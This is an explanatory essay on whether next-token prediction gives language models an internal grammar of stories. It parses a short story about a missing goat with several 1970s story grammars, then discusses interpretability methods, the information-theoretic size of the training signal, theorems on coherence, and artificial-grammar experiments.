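# Does next-token prediction give language models an internal grammar of stories?

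## What a story grammar is and how one could show up inside a model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers until those probabilities fit a very large collection of writing, including novels, fairy tales, manuals, news reports and computer code. Nobody gives it rules about plots, yet it writes stories in which something goes wrong, somebody tries to fix it, and the attempt succeeds or fails.

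One explanation for how language models write stories is that next-token prediction alone gives them abstract knowledge of genre and plot, a kind of grammar for stories. Psychologists wrote such grammars for human readers in the 1970s. Another explanation is that models can do well with much less, such as common patterns of phrasing and a huge memory for existing tales. The stories may look the same either way, so much of the research examines the numbers inside the models.

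*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) surveys a growing literature that applies theories of narrative to language models. These studies mostly prompt models, or train them further, to label or produce narrative structure. Whether next-token prediction has already given a model some of that structure is a separate question, and answering it requires a fairly precise description of the structure.

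### Parsing a short story

Take this story:

> (1) Mara kept goats on a hill above a river. (2) One evening her youngest goat did not come home. (3) Mara wanted to find it before dark. (4) She crossed the river and searched the reeds on the far bank. (5) She found the goat there and carried it home.

A story grammar is a set of rewrite rules that builds stories from parts that do not depend on the plot. Each rule has one category on the left of an arrow and the parts that make up that category on the right. Parsing a story means applying the rules, starting from the category "Story", until every part corresponds to a piece of the text. The result is a tree, much like the one a linguist draws for a sentence.

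Rumelhart (1975), in *Notes on a schema for stories*, wrote eleven such rules for simple stories. Gervás, Lönneker-Rodman and colleagues (2006), in *Narrative Models*, reprint them, and Lang and Goldman (1992), in *Toward a Knowledge Representation for Simple Narratives*, add the notes that accompany most of the rules and state how the parts depend on each other. Mara's story needs these:

| Rule | How the parts depend on each other |
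|---|---|
| Story → Setting + Episode | the setting allows the episode |
| Episode → Event + Reaction | the event initiates the reaction |
| Reaction → Internal Response + Overt Response | the internal response motivates the overt one |
| Overt Response → an Action, or a series of Attempts | the attempts follow one another in time |
| Attempt → Plan + Application | the plan motivates the application |
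| Application → any Preactions + Action + Consequence | the preactions allow the rest; the action causes, initiates or allows the consequence |

Sentence 1 is the setting, and everything after it is the episode. Sentence 2 is the event. Sentences 3 to 5 make up Mara's reaction. Her wish to find the goat is the internal response, and what she does about it is the overt response. The overt response consists of one attempt, which has an unstated plan (go and look on the far bank), an action in sentence 4 and a consequence in sentence 5.

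The notes in the right-hand column of the table are an essential part of the grammar. If sentence 2 were replaced with "One evening it rained", the text would still have an event followed by a wish and a search, so the order of categories would be intact. But the rain would not initiate the search, and the story would no longer make sense. Lang and Goldman thought that much of the insight in Rumelhart's grammar was in these notes, and complained that he had left them vague. A language model that had learned only the order of the categories would have learned about half of the grammar.

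Mandler and Johnson's (1977) scheme, in *Remembrance of things parsed*, divides the same story slightly differently. *From Aristotle to Gabriel*, a long survey of theories of narrative, describes the scheme as having six basic parts: setting, beginning, reaction, attempt, outcome and ending. Mara's goal falls under the reaction. Sentence 5 splits in two, since finding the goat is the outcome of the search and carrying it home is the ending. Stein (1978), in *How Children Understand Stories*, points out that a boundary can fall in the middle of a sentence because the category depends on what a stretch of text does in the story.

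Stein uses a third scheme, which she developed with Christine Glenn. It has a setting plus an episode of five parts in a fixed order: initiating event, internal response (which includes the goal), attempt, consequence and reaction. An episode can lose some of these parts and still be complete if the text has a purpose, an overt action toward it, and a result. In this theory, listeners fill in what the text leaves out, so if sentence 3 were deleted, they would still know why Mara is wading in the reeds.

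Give or take a name, the schemes share five labels: setting, initiating event, goal, attempt and outcome. A compact grammar over those labels is enough for Mara:

```
Story   → Setting + Episode
Episode → Initiating event + Goal + Attempt(s) + Outcome
Attempt → Action(s), or a whole Episode
```

The last line follows Perry Thorndyke, another psychologist of the 1970s, whose ten-rule grammar (which *From Aristotle to Gabriel* reproduces) lets an attempt be an entire episode. This makes the grammar recursive, because an episode can contain an episode, which can contain another. Inserting four sentences between sentences 3 and 4 of the story gives an example.

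> (a) But a flood had carried off the footbridge. (b) She needed a boat. (c) She offered the miller a cheese for the use of his boat. (d) The miller took the cheese and handed her the oars.

The other five sentences stay exactly as they were. The tree is now:

```
Story
  Setting                 (1) Mara keeps goats
  Episode: the goat
    Initiating event      (2) the goat is missing
    Goal                  (3) find it before dark
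    Attempt
      Episode: the boat
        Initiating event  (a) the footbridge is gone
        Goal              (b) get a boat
        Attempt           (c) offer the miller a cheese
        Outcome           (d) he hands over the oars
    Attempt               (4) cross and search the reeds
    Outcome               (5) goat found and carried home
```

Rumelhart's own rules also produce a nested structure here, but in a different way. Getting the boat would be a preaction (a subgoal and the attempts to reach it), which allows the search that follows. That rule has no slot for the missing footbridge, so sentence (a) is left unattached. Such mismatches are common. Thomas Pavel's later grammar, from 1985, uses only a problem, a solution and an optional auxiliary. So there is no single tree for a model's internal states to match, and failing to find Rumelhart's exact categories in a model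 would not show that it lacks a story grammar.

Some story grammars, such as Stein and Glenn's, have no nesting, so episodes follow one another but never contain other episodes. Stein gives the example of Goldilocks, who eats the porridge and then, tired, tries out the chairs. The first episode sets up the second without directly causing it, a link that Stein and Glenn label THEN. They use AND when the two episodes could have happened in either order, and CAUSE when the first ensures the second.

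The difference between chaining and nesting can be put in symbols. Write *e*, *g*, *a* and *o* for initiating event, goal, attempt and outcome. Two chained episodes give the sequence *e g a o e g a o*. Mara and the boat give *e g e g a o a o*. In a grammar that only chains, the current category settles what may come next: after an outcome, the story either stops or starts a new episode. With nesting it doesn't. The *o* of sentence (d) and the *o* of sentence (5) are the same category, but after sentence (d) the story has to go back to the search, and after sentence (5) it can end. What separates the two is the number of goals still open, and to continue sensibly one also has to know which goal it is. Stories can in principle nest to any depth, as in

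*(e g)ⁿ a oⁿ*,

where *n* episodes open before any of them closes. No fixed amount of memory is enough for every value of *n*. Real stories seldom go beyond a few levels, so in practice a modest memory would do, and that makes nesting harder to demonstrate than it might seem from the formula.

### Where the rules came from

All these grammars descend from Vladimir Propp's *Morphology of the Folktale*, a Russian study of the 1920s. Propp described 100 Russian fairy tales as sequences of what he called functions, which are acts considered apart from who performs them and how. One function is the interdiction, in which somebody forbids the hero to do something. A mother who tells her son to keep a door shut and a king who forbids his daughter to leave the palace perform the same function. Propp held that the number of functions is limited and, according to Gervás and colleagues, worked out a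 formula for how they can combine.

Rumelhart took from Propp the idea of parts that don't depend on content. From the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had studied how people misremember stories, he took the idea of a schema, a mental structure that shapes how a listener understands a text. Combining these ideas turned Propp's row of functions into a tree and his description of texts into a hypothesis about minds. Stein sees no guarantee that a pattern an analyst finds in many stories matches the structure in a listener's head, and the psychologists had to run memory experiments to argue that it does. Similarly, a pattern in the stories that a language model reads and writes may not match whatever is in its hidden states.

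It is also unclear how general such a grammar should be. Propp's functions are specific to fairy tales. In 1973, Benjamin Colby published a partial grammar for the folktales of Arctic peoples (he wrote "Eskimo") and expected it to apply only to their stories. He thought such regularities exist only where storytellers share a culture. According to *From Aristotle to Gabriel*, five of his sixteen rules link the kind of resolution to the kind of motivation that opened the tale. Mara's story has a mild form of this link, since its outcome has to concern the goat. If Colby was right, knowing a genre partly means knowing how its plots go, and a language model might have many small story grammars but no general one.

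Story grammars are easy to confuse with scripts, which Roger Schank and Robert Abelson introduced in 1977. A script is a stored list of the concrete actions that make up one familiar kind of occasion. In the restaurant script that Bower, Black and Turner (1979) set out, the cook gives the food to the waitress, the waitress brings it to the customer, and the customer eats, then later gets the bill, leaves a tip and pays the cashier. People who read that John went to a restaurant and ordered lasagna can answer that he ate it and got a bill, though the text states neither fact. They infer both from the script, which applies only to restaurants. A story grammar's rules, such as the rule that an attempt follows a goal, apply to stories on any subject but don't specify concrete actions like bringing a bill. Scripts are an obvious thing for a language model to learn, because the same sequences recur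 in thousands of texts. A model that correctly continues a restaurant story may therefore be relying only on the restaurant script, not on a story grammar.

Liu and colleagues use *fabula* for the events of a story in the order they happened, and *discourse* for the telling. Story grammars mostly describe the events, but a language model receives only the telling, which might begin, "Mara came home at midnight with a wet goat across her shoulders." Nancy Johnson and Jean Mandler's revised grammar of 1980 allows for this difference with rules that delete or move parts without spoiling the story. An episode can omit its beginning, its more complex kind of reaction or its ending, but only one of the three, and the goal can appear outside its usual place. These variants are useful for testing models because they change the order of the words but not the plot.

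### What happens inside a language model

A model reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Goat" might be one token and "footbridge" two. Next-token prediction means training the model to assign a high probability to each token, given all the tokens before it. For a text with tokens *x₁* to *x_T*, training adjusts the model to lower the sum

*L* = − Σₜ log *p*(*xₜ* | *x₁*, …, *xₜ₋₁*)

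over the whole collection. Suppose the text so far ends in "She found the". If the model gives "goat" a probability of one half, the token adds about 0.7 to the sum; at one in a hundred it adds about 4.6. Plots and genres appear nowhere in the formula. If a model comes to represent them, it can only be because doing so makes the words easier to predict.

A language model turns its input into a prediction through a series of layers, often dozens of them. At each token, each layer computes a list of numbers, typically thousands long, from what the layer below computed at that token and the earlier ones. This list is called the hidden state. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's hidden state. The hidden state at the word "oars" in sentence (d) can therefore reflect anything in the story up to "oars" and nothing after it, so it is a natural place to look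 for a record that the search for the goat is still unfinished.

A model that has had only this training, on general text, is called a base model. The assistants most people use have also gone through post-training, which is further training on instructions, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for completed tasks. Post-training changes how a model writes, including how it writes stories. If an assistant always ends its stories in reconciliation, the habit may come from the books it learned to predict or from the people who rated its answers. Claims about what prediction alone produces therefore need evidence from base models, or at least a comparison with them.

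Four methods for examining or altering hidden states come up again and again in this research.

A **probe** is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's hidden states, such as whether the current sentence is an attempt or an outcome. If the probe also works on stories outside its training data, the hidden states contain information about that property. A probe cannot show whether the model uses that information.

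**Ablation** tests what a model uses. The researcher replaces the output of chosen components with zero or an average value and measures what changes. If removing a few components stopped the model from returning to the goat but left its grammar and vocabulary intact, those components would matter for something like nesting.

In **steering**, the researcher adds a direction *v* to the hidden state *h* while the model runs. Later layers then receive *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. If a direction represents "the outcome is due", adding it should push the model toward resolving the story, whatever the story is about.

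A **sparse autoencoder feature** is one of the many directions a second network uses to decompose a hidden state, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers look at which passages activate a feature and try to identify what they have in common. This can reveal categories that nobody thought to probe for, but the name given to a feature is a guess until other tests support it.

### Four claims of different strength

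The claim that language models have an internal grammar of stories could mean at least four things. Confusing them is probably the most common mistake on the subject, because people cite evidence for a claim that is easy to show as support for one that is harder to show.

**Genre signal** is the weakest claim. It holds if a model's hidden states distinguish kinds of text, such as a story from an explanation or a comedy from a tragedy. Mara's story shares most of its subject matter with this line from a husbandry manual: "Goats on hill pasture sometimes fail to return in the evening." For the claim to hold, hidden states must differ between the two in a way that also separates other stories from other manuals. A single label that stays the same throughout the text would be enough.

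**State tracking** requires a representation that changes as the story proceeds. The hidden states would have to record that the goat is missing after sentence 2, that Mara has the oars and the miller has the cheese after sentence (d), and that she is on the far bank by the end of sentence 4. A model with this information should assign a low probability to Mara then eating the cheese. This is a substantial ability, but following a recipe or the record of a chess game requires it just as much, and none of these facts involves a category such as attempt or outcome.

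**Plot order** brings in the grammar's categories. Suppose a second story is about a man whose visa runs out on a Monday, who wants to stay until spring and who queues at a ministry with a folder of papers. Queuing at the ministry and searching the reeds share no words and very little else. For plot order to be true of a model, some part of its hidden state would have to be the same in both places because both are attempts, and the model would have to use that part to predict that a result comes next. It would also have to connect the right parts of the story, so that the result it predicts for the man in the queue is about the visa. This claim requires only chained episodes. A model that contained Stein and Glenn's grammar would satisfy it completely.

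**Nesting** is the strongest claim, and it applies at sentence (d). The miller has handed over the oars, so one goal has reached its outcome. A model that tracked only which category follows which would have no basis for predicting more story over "and they all lived happily ever after". A model that represents nesting keeps track of the goal of finding the goat throughout the events with the cheese, closes the inner episode at (d) and returns to the outer one.

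A model that only tracks the situation has a record that the goat is still missing, and that alone might be enough to bring the goat back into the story. To distinguish this model from one that represents nesting, one could change sentence 3 so that Mara shrugs, because her goats always find their own way back, and wants to cross the river to visit her sister. The goat is still missing, but getting it back is no longer anyone's goal. After the oars change hands, a model that represents nesting should continue the story with Mara going to her sister.

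### Two rival explanations

Suppose a model passes some test for plot order. Before anybody credits it with rules about plots, two duller explanations have to go.

The first is surface statistics, meaning regularities of wording, punctuation and nearby words that allow good prediction without any representation of plot. Stories are full of them. Stein notes that phrases such as "one day", "suddenly" and "finally" help to mark where one category stops and the next begins. In Mara's story, "One evening" marks the initiating event and "wanted to" marks the goal. A probe could also rely on position. In the five-sentence version each sentence matches one category, so the probe could label them all correctly by counting full stops. The nested version prevents this, which is one reason to prefer it. Other checks are to remove the telltale phrases, move the goal, or leave it unstated as in the version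 without sentence 3, and then see whether the probe still works.

The second rival explanation is that the model completes a pattern from remembered examples, without general rules. Mara's story resembles the parable of the lost sheep, in which a shepherd notices that one animal is missing, goes after it, finds it and carries it home on his shoulders. A large training set must contain many versions of that parable. A model could continue sentence 4 by retrieving a similar story and swapping the sheep for a goat, and the continuation would parse perfectly.

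A program can tell stories without a story grammar. MINSTREL, which Scott Turner built in the early 1990s, produced tales of King Arthur's knights. Turner started from Propp, but the finished program worked by adapting stored cases to new problems, and Gervás and colleagues quote him as saying that "Propp's intriguing little grammar was nowhere to be seen." His case base and his model of the story world together amounted to about one or two short stories. BRUTUS, a program by Selmer Bringsjord and David Ferrucci, had an explicit story grammar that broke down step by step into paragraphs and types of sentence. Someone reading only the printed stories would have had a hard time telling which program contained the grammar.

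A language model has far more stories to draw on than MINSTREL had, so the explanation from memory is stronger. But memory is hard to separate from grammar, because a remembered template such as "someone loses X, looks for X, finds X" already leaves X open, and a template with enough open places is hard to distinguish from a rule. The practical question is how well the ability extends to goals and obstacles that no training text is likely to combine, to stories told out of the usual order, and to a third level of nesting, where the miller won't part with his boat until somebody gets his cat down from the roof.

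## Why predicting the next word could reward learning how stories are built

A remembered template and a general rule would both help a model guess the word after "She crossed the river and searched the". Training rewards learning either one only to the extent that it lowers the model's prediction loss. The reduction at a single plot turn is a fraction of a bit, and plot turns are rare.

### What the loss consists of

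It helps to measure the loss in bits, with logarithms to base 2, so that a word at probability one half adds one bit. Write *P* for the true probabilities of texts and *Q* for the model's. Averaged over many texts, the loss splits into two parts:

average loss = *H*(*P*) + *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*)

*H*(*P*) is the entropy of the text, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody could be sure that Mara would offer the miller a cheese and not a pair of gloves. *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) is the divergence between text and model, the average of log₂(*P*/*Q*) over real texts. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. That the loss is the sum of these two terms is a textbook identity, which *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves in a few lines as a step toward a much harder result about coherence.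 Training can't change the entropy, so whatever a model learns from prediction alone has to come from shrinking the divergence.

Genre affects the divergence as a latent variable, a property of a text that nobody writes down but that shapes its words. Let *z* be the genre, *c* the text so far and *x* the next word. Then

*P*(*x* | *c*) = Σ_z *P*(*z* | *c*) *P*(*x* | *c*, *z*)

The probabilities for the next word differ by genre, and the text so far, *c*, determines how much weight each genre's probabilities should get. A model that ignores the clues to genre in *c* uses the wrong weights, which raises its loss by the divergence between the correctly weighted prediction and its own.

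Suppose the next word in a play, after "and before nightfall the two of them were", is either "married" or "buried". The probability of "married" is 0.8 in a comedy and 0.1 in a tragedy, and half of all plays are comedies. A model that infers from the earlier scenes that the play is 90% likely to be a comedy gives "married" a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, while a model that ignores genre gives it 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

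Say 0.73 is right, meaning that 73 in 100 plays that look like this one end in a wedding. When the word turns out to be "married", the informed model's loss is 0.45 bits and the other model's is 1.15. When it is "buried", the informed model does worse, at 1.89 bits against 0.86. Weighted by how often each happens, the informed model saves

0.73 log₂(0.73/0.45) + 0.27 log₂(0.27/0.55) ≈ 0.23 bits.

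If the other half of the plays look 90% like tragedies, the right probability of a wedding in those is 0.17. The average of 0.73 and 0.17 is 0.45, so the model that ignores genre predicts weddings at the correct overall rate, and counting weddings would not reveal its error. It still loses about a quarter of a bit on each prediction.

### A real but weak signal

If a choice like this comes once in 500 tokens, the saving averages about 0.0005 bits per token. A pattern in English grammar that saved 0.1 bits at every tenth token would save an average of 0.01 bits per token, about twenty times as much. A model would therefore probably learn the grammar long before it learned about weddings.

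The signal is still detectable if both models are run on the same plays. The informed one should be ahead by two standard errors after about 45 such choices, or some 23,000 tokens, the length of a short novella. But training never compares two finished models. It makes small adjustments to one network, and every other token in the batch affects the same weights. An effect of 0.0005 bits per token has to accumulate over a great many batches before it noticeably changes the network. The amount of data therefore matters, because a million tokens of drama contain 2,000 such choices, while a billion contain two million, worth roughly 460,000 bits.

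There is also a decent argument that training should favour abstract categories over specific ones. Suppose a collection has a thousand kinds of plot, such as one about lost animals and another about expiring visas. If the model learns a separate rule for each kind, each rule gets only a thousandth of the evidence. A shared category such as "somebody has just made an attempt, so a result is due" would slightly improve predictions in all thousand kinds and take up fewer of the model's parameters. Researchers have worked out how many examples a network needs to discover such categories in artificial hierarchical languages. But the argument shows only that a shared category would help, because a network with room for a thousand separate rules, and enough text to learn them, could reach the same loss.

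### How much the distant past helps

Plots stretch over pages, so if they matter for prediction, a model should predict better when it can see more of the preceding text. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, measured this with four base models and 500 scanned library books, mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The models predicted the same 32-token stretches with increasing amounts of the preceding text. As the context grew from 16 tokens to about 100 kilobytes, the models' uncertainty fell by 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token. Each doubling of the context helped about four fifths as much as the one before, and the researchers found no distance at which older text stopped being useful.

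That is thousands of times the saving from the wedding example, large enough that plot could account for part of it. But Lufkin and colleagues did not break the gain down by cause. A long context also supplies the characters' names, the subject, the author's habits of phrase and presumably the scanner's recurring mistakes.

The researchers tested whether the order of the earlier text matters by cutting it into chunks and shuffling all but the last. Shuffling reduced the predictive information, which would not happen if the model only counted words. But the drop was smallest for chunks of 2,400 tokens, or several pages, the size at which shuffling scrambles a plot while leaving most paragraphs whole.

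*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025), an earlier study of mostly web text, followed a model of 1.7 billion parameters through its training. The model's predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly, as we would expect if long contexts provide a weak training signal. The study also found that about half of the fall in uncertainty with longer contexts came from a growing share of tokens that became almost certain. Many of these are probably names and repeated phrases, since plot turns are seldom that predictable.

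Scheibner and colleagues consider several kinds of structure that could produce such curves: direct links between distant words, a latent variable that the whole text shares, or a hierarchy like that of a grammar. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits the slow decline by assuming that the remaining uncertainty is about which grammar the text follows, but it fits equally well over a wide range of settings. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reproduces the entropy and long-range information curves of natural languages with an artificial source made of nodes that update at different rates. When all the nodes update at the same rate, long-range information drops by 18%. The slowly changing nodes carry some of the dependence between distant tokens, a bit like a genre or a stage of a plot would. But the source contains no stories, so the curves are compatible with a story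 grammar but aren't evidence of one.

### Weighing the possible explanations of a text

The informed model in the wedding example could use Bayes' rule to arrive at 90%. Suppose comedy and tragedy start out equally likely, and a case of mistaken identity is three times as likely in a comedy. Seeing one moves the odds to 3 to 1 in favor of comedy. If a scheming servant is also three times as likely in a comedy, and the two clues are independent within each genre, the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. If a ghost then appears, and ghosts are three times as likely in tragedies, the odds fall back to 3 to 1 and the probability of "married" falls from 0.73 to about 0.63. A perfect next-word predictor would have to behave as if it did this calculation, and researchers have looked for such running estimates in hidden states.

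Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this idea to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its input. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", though nobody trained it to learn from examples. They trace this ability to the fact that real documents are coherent. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from name to nationality to occupation, so predicting them well requires working out that the text is a biography. The same inference also works on a list of examples.

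In their mathematical version, each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a source that moves between hidden states at random and emits a token from each. A latent "concept", drawn once per document, sets the probabilities of the moves. This fits a simple theory of stories fairly well. The concept resembles a genre, which stays the same throughout, and the hidden state resembles the current stage of the plot. A source with states for initiating event, goal, attempt and outcome could generate a chain of episodes of any length, but it could not nest them to unlimited depth, because it has a fixed number of states. So even if the account is entirely right, it explains only how a model could learn plot order and gives no reason to think it learns nesting.

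Xie and colleagues prove that as the number of examples in the prompt grows, the model's prediction becomes the best one for the right concept. This holds if the concept differs enough from its rivals to outweigh how unusual the prompt is. The prompt is unusual because it joins separate examples, so "German" may be followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", which rarely happens in a real biography. The proof assumes that the model has matched the training distribution exactly, so the result holds for anything that produces the same probabilities, regardless of how it works internally.

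They then trained real networks on about ten million tokens from five artificial concepts. Some were transformers, the design behind most current language models, in which each token can draw directly on all earlier ones. The others were LSTMs, an older recurrent design that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token. Both kinds learned from examples in the input, and did better with more and longer examples. A transformer lost this ability when the training data came from a single concept or from random transitions. It also failed on concepts missing from its training data. If story knowledge works like this, a model might recognise any genre in its training data but fail on a new one, much as Colby expected of his folktale grammar.

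The Bayesian account also puts few limits on what the latent variable can be. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists versions in which it is a topic, and allows any latent information that helps. A model that inferred that a text is about goats would fit the account as well as one that inferred that an outcome is due.

### A theorem about coherence

A model could predict each next word almost correctly and still produce text that goes wrong over a few hundred words. Cao and Vempala show that, under certain conditions, minimising the loss prevents this.

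They define a distinguisher as an observer that reads a real text up to some point, then reads the next *k* tokens, which come from either the real text or the model, and returns 0 or 1. For Mara's story, the observer might read as far as the miller handing over the oars, look at the next 300 tokens, and return 1 if the search for the goat never resumes. If it returns 1 for 5% of human continuations and 40% of the model's, the gap at that point is 0.35. The observer's *advantage* is this gap averaged over all positions in all texts. A model is ε-indistinguishable from real text if no observer within a given size and running time has an advantage above ε. The limits matter because an observer with unlimited resources could detect far subtler differences.

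The theorem applies to recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a limited set of numbers forward as their working memory. For any choice of ε, *k* and limits on the observer, minimising next-token loss over such networks, with their size chosen by a simple procedure, gives an ε-indistinguishable model. If ℓ is the largest observer allowed, the model's size is at most of the order of

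*k*²(ℓ + *k*)/ε⁴

for a fixed vocabulary. The length of the documents doesn't appear in it.

The proof uses any successful observer to build a better model. If an observer has advantage α, the new model takes the existing model's probabilities for all continuations of *k* tokens, multiplies the probability of each one that the observer flags by *e*^(−α), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Cao and Vempala show that this lowers the loss by at least α²/4*k* per token (in natural logarithms), and that a slightly larger recurrent network can carry it out. So if the best network of one size has a loss less than ε²/4*k* above that of the best network of the next size up, no observer can have an advantage above ε against it, because such an observer would provide a bigger improvement. Large improvements must eventually run out, since the loss can't fall below zero. If the starting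 size is picked at random from a long enough range, training two sizes is enough to find such a network at least 90% of the time. Surprisingly, nobody has to know which observers exist, because training on next words alone rules out all such observers at once.

This result is encouraging for stories but rather remote from real language models. The theorem requires the lowest possible loss for each network size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. The loss is also defined over the true distribution of texts, which leaves open how much data is needed. The network's running time can grow exponentially with *k*. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some kinds of text, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. For example, a small program can check the prime factors of a huge number by multiplying them, but finding those factors is believed to be intractable.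 The proof also relies on how a recurrent network stores its past, so it does not cover transformers as it stands.

The assumption that training finds the minimum is a strong one. During training, the model always receives the correct earlier words, even where it would have written something else. Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that on certain tasks this setup fails to produce an accurate next-token predictor at all. A transformer and Mamba, a newer recurrent design, both fail on their test case, a minimal planning task. A detective story could pose a similar problem. Once the text has named the culprit, the rest of the confession is easy to predict, so a model can do well on most of the words without learning to plan the solution.

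The averaging in the definition of advantage also hides rare mistakes. If the check on Mara's goat applies at one position in 1,000, a gap of 0.35 at those positions becomes an overall advantage of only 0.00035. To rule out an advantage that small, ε can be no larger than 0.00035, which makes 1/ε⁴ at least about 67 trillion. That is a very loose upper bound. For the wedding choice, the proof guarantees a saving of about a ten-millionth of a bit per token, whereas the direct calculation gave 0.0005. A much smaller network may well handle nested goals, but the theorem gives little reason to expect it.

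### Same predictions, different mechanisms

Suppose that training succeeds completely and the model's continuations are as coherent as human ones. Does it then contain a story grammar?

A model computes each prediction from its last hidden state, so if it gives "married" a probability of 0.73 after one text and 0.17 after another, the two hidden states must differ. They must therefore contain some trace of what separates the texts, but that trace could be different in every play. A genre signal in the full sense requires a difference that carries over from one comedy to the next, and predictions alone don't show that.

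For the stronger claims the gap is wider. Take the nested pattern (*e g*)ⁿ *a* *o*ⁿ again, and suppose that no story in the training text goes deeper than three levels. One model counts the open goals and closes them one by one. Another has stored three patterns:

```
e g a o
e g e g a o o
e g e g e g a o o o
```

The two models make the same predictions on every story in the collection and have the same loss. Only the counting model has anything like the rule for nesting, and their predictions differ when stories are nested four levels deep, which never happened in training.

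Two models can have the same information but arrange it differently. If a model's final step multiplies the hidden state *h* by a matrix *W*, you can replace *h* with *Mh* and *W* with *WM*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *M*, without changing any prediction. So "outcome" doesn't have to occupy any particular direction in the hidden state.

The improved network in Cao and Vempala's proof is an extreme example of how a model could produce coherent stories without a story grammar. It uses brute force, going through every possible continuation of *k* tokens and lowering the weight of the bad ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and *k* = 300, there are 10^1500 possible continuations. No trained model works like this. Any information about stories would be in the checker that identifies bad continuations, which might be a grammar or a long list of unrelated faults.

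A more realistic alternative is kernel regression, which predicts by averaging the outcomes of earlier examples, with more weight on the ones most similar to the present case. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) explains the behaviour this way, starting from the same mixture of hidden Markov models as Xie and colleagues. Kernel regression is closer to MINSTREL's adapted cases than to a set of rules. A model using it could behave as if it had inferred the latent variable without computing a probability for it.

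Actual models don't match the text perfectly, which leaves still more room for models with similar losses to differ in what they have learned. A model could lack the wedding rule completely and be only 0.0005 bits per token worse off, a difference that a slightly better grasp of punctuation could cancel out. Xie and colleagues found a clear case of similar losses with different abilities. On their artificial data with a vocabulary of 50, a 16-layer transformer reached a loss of 1.33 on held-out text, and an LSTM with a quarter as many parameters reached 1.35. Given 64 examples in the input, the transformer answered correctly 85% of the time and the LSTM 96%. The LSTM was slightly worse at predicting ordinary documents but much better at using the latent concept when the input looked unlike any document in training. Xie and colleagues suggest that an LSTM may simply resemble a hidden Markov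 model more closely, in which case the difference in accuracy came from the network's design and could not have been predicted from the loss.

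## Experiments with artificial languages whose grammar is known

Xie and colleagues could tell that the LSTM made better use of the latent concept because they had built the process that generated the text and knew each document's concept. Nobody knows the underlying structure of a novel in this way, or even that of Mara's story, which different story grammars parse differently. In an artificial language, a program derives each sentence from a known tree, so researchers can check every hidden symbol against its true value and calculate the lowest loss that any predictor could reach.

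The source in that experiment was a chain of states, each leading to the next. Researchers need a tree-structured source to test whether prediction can teach a network categories that contain other categories.

### A language made of random rules

Most of this work uses the random hierarchy model, a recipe for artificial languages that Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023). Each language it produces is a context-free grammar, meaning a set of rewrite rules in which the way a symbol expands never depends on what surrounds it. Four numbers set its size:

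- the depth *L*, which is the number of rounds of rewriting between the top symbol and the visible tokens
- the branching factor *s*, the number of symbols that replace each symbol
- the vocabulary *v*, the number of different symbols at each level
- *m*, the number of interchangeable productions (ways to expand) that each symbol has

For each level, the recipe randomly selects *vm* of the *vˢ* possible strings of length *s* and assigns *m* of them to each symbol of the level above. No string is assigned to two symbols, so a string always identifies its parent symbol. The *m* strings with the same parent are synonyms. Replacing one with another produces another grammatical sentence and leaves the tree above the replacement unchanged.

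Here is a language with *L* = 2, *s* = 2, *v* = 3 and *m* = 2:

```
Top level:     A → p q  or  q r     B → q p  or  p r     C → r p  or  r q
Bottom level:  p → x y  or  z x     q → y x  or  y y     r → x z  or  x x
```

To make a sentence, draw a top symbol at random, say B. Toss a coin to choose between its two productions, and suppose the result is *p r*. Toss again for each of those symbols, so that *p* becomes *z x* and *r* becomes *x z*. The sentence is *z x x z*:

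```
        B
      /   \
     p     r
    / \   / \
   z   x x   z
```

This language has 24 sentences, out of 81 possible strings of four letters. The number of sentences rises very fast with depth. With 32 symbols per level, 8 productions per symbol and five levels of pairs, there are about 3 × 10²⁹ sentences, each 32 tokens long. A network that handles new sentences from such a language can't be looking them up.

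### How a network could find the hidden symbols

A learner that sees only strings like *z x x z* has no direct evidence that *x y* and *z x* belong together. But it can count which letter follows each opening pair:

| Opening pair | Hidden symbol | Next letter is *x* | Next letter is *y* | Next letter is *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x y* or *z x* | *p* | 50% | 50% | never |
| *y x* or *y y* | *q* | 75% | never | 25% |
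| *x z* or *x x* | *r* | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The pair *x y* looks more like *x z* than like *z x*, but the counts group it with *z x*. Synonyms such as *x y* and *z x* must have the same row of counts, because once the hidden symbol is *p*, the choice between them is random and affects nothing else in the sentence. The learner can therefore group pairs by what tends to occur around them.

The learner can then treat each group as a single new letter, which turns *z x x z* into *p r*. In a deeper language, *p r* would be only the first half of a longer string. The learner could sort *p r*, *p q* and the other pairs by what follows them, as it did with the letters, and so work out the tree one level at a time.

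Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, turn this procedure into an explicit algorithm and point out that it stops just below the top level of the grammar. A learner cannot discover that *p q* and *q r* both come from A, however much text it reads, because there is nothing outside the sentence for them to correlate with. Prediction would also fail to teach a model a genre that made no difference to any other part of the text.

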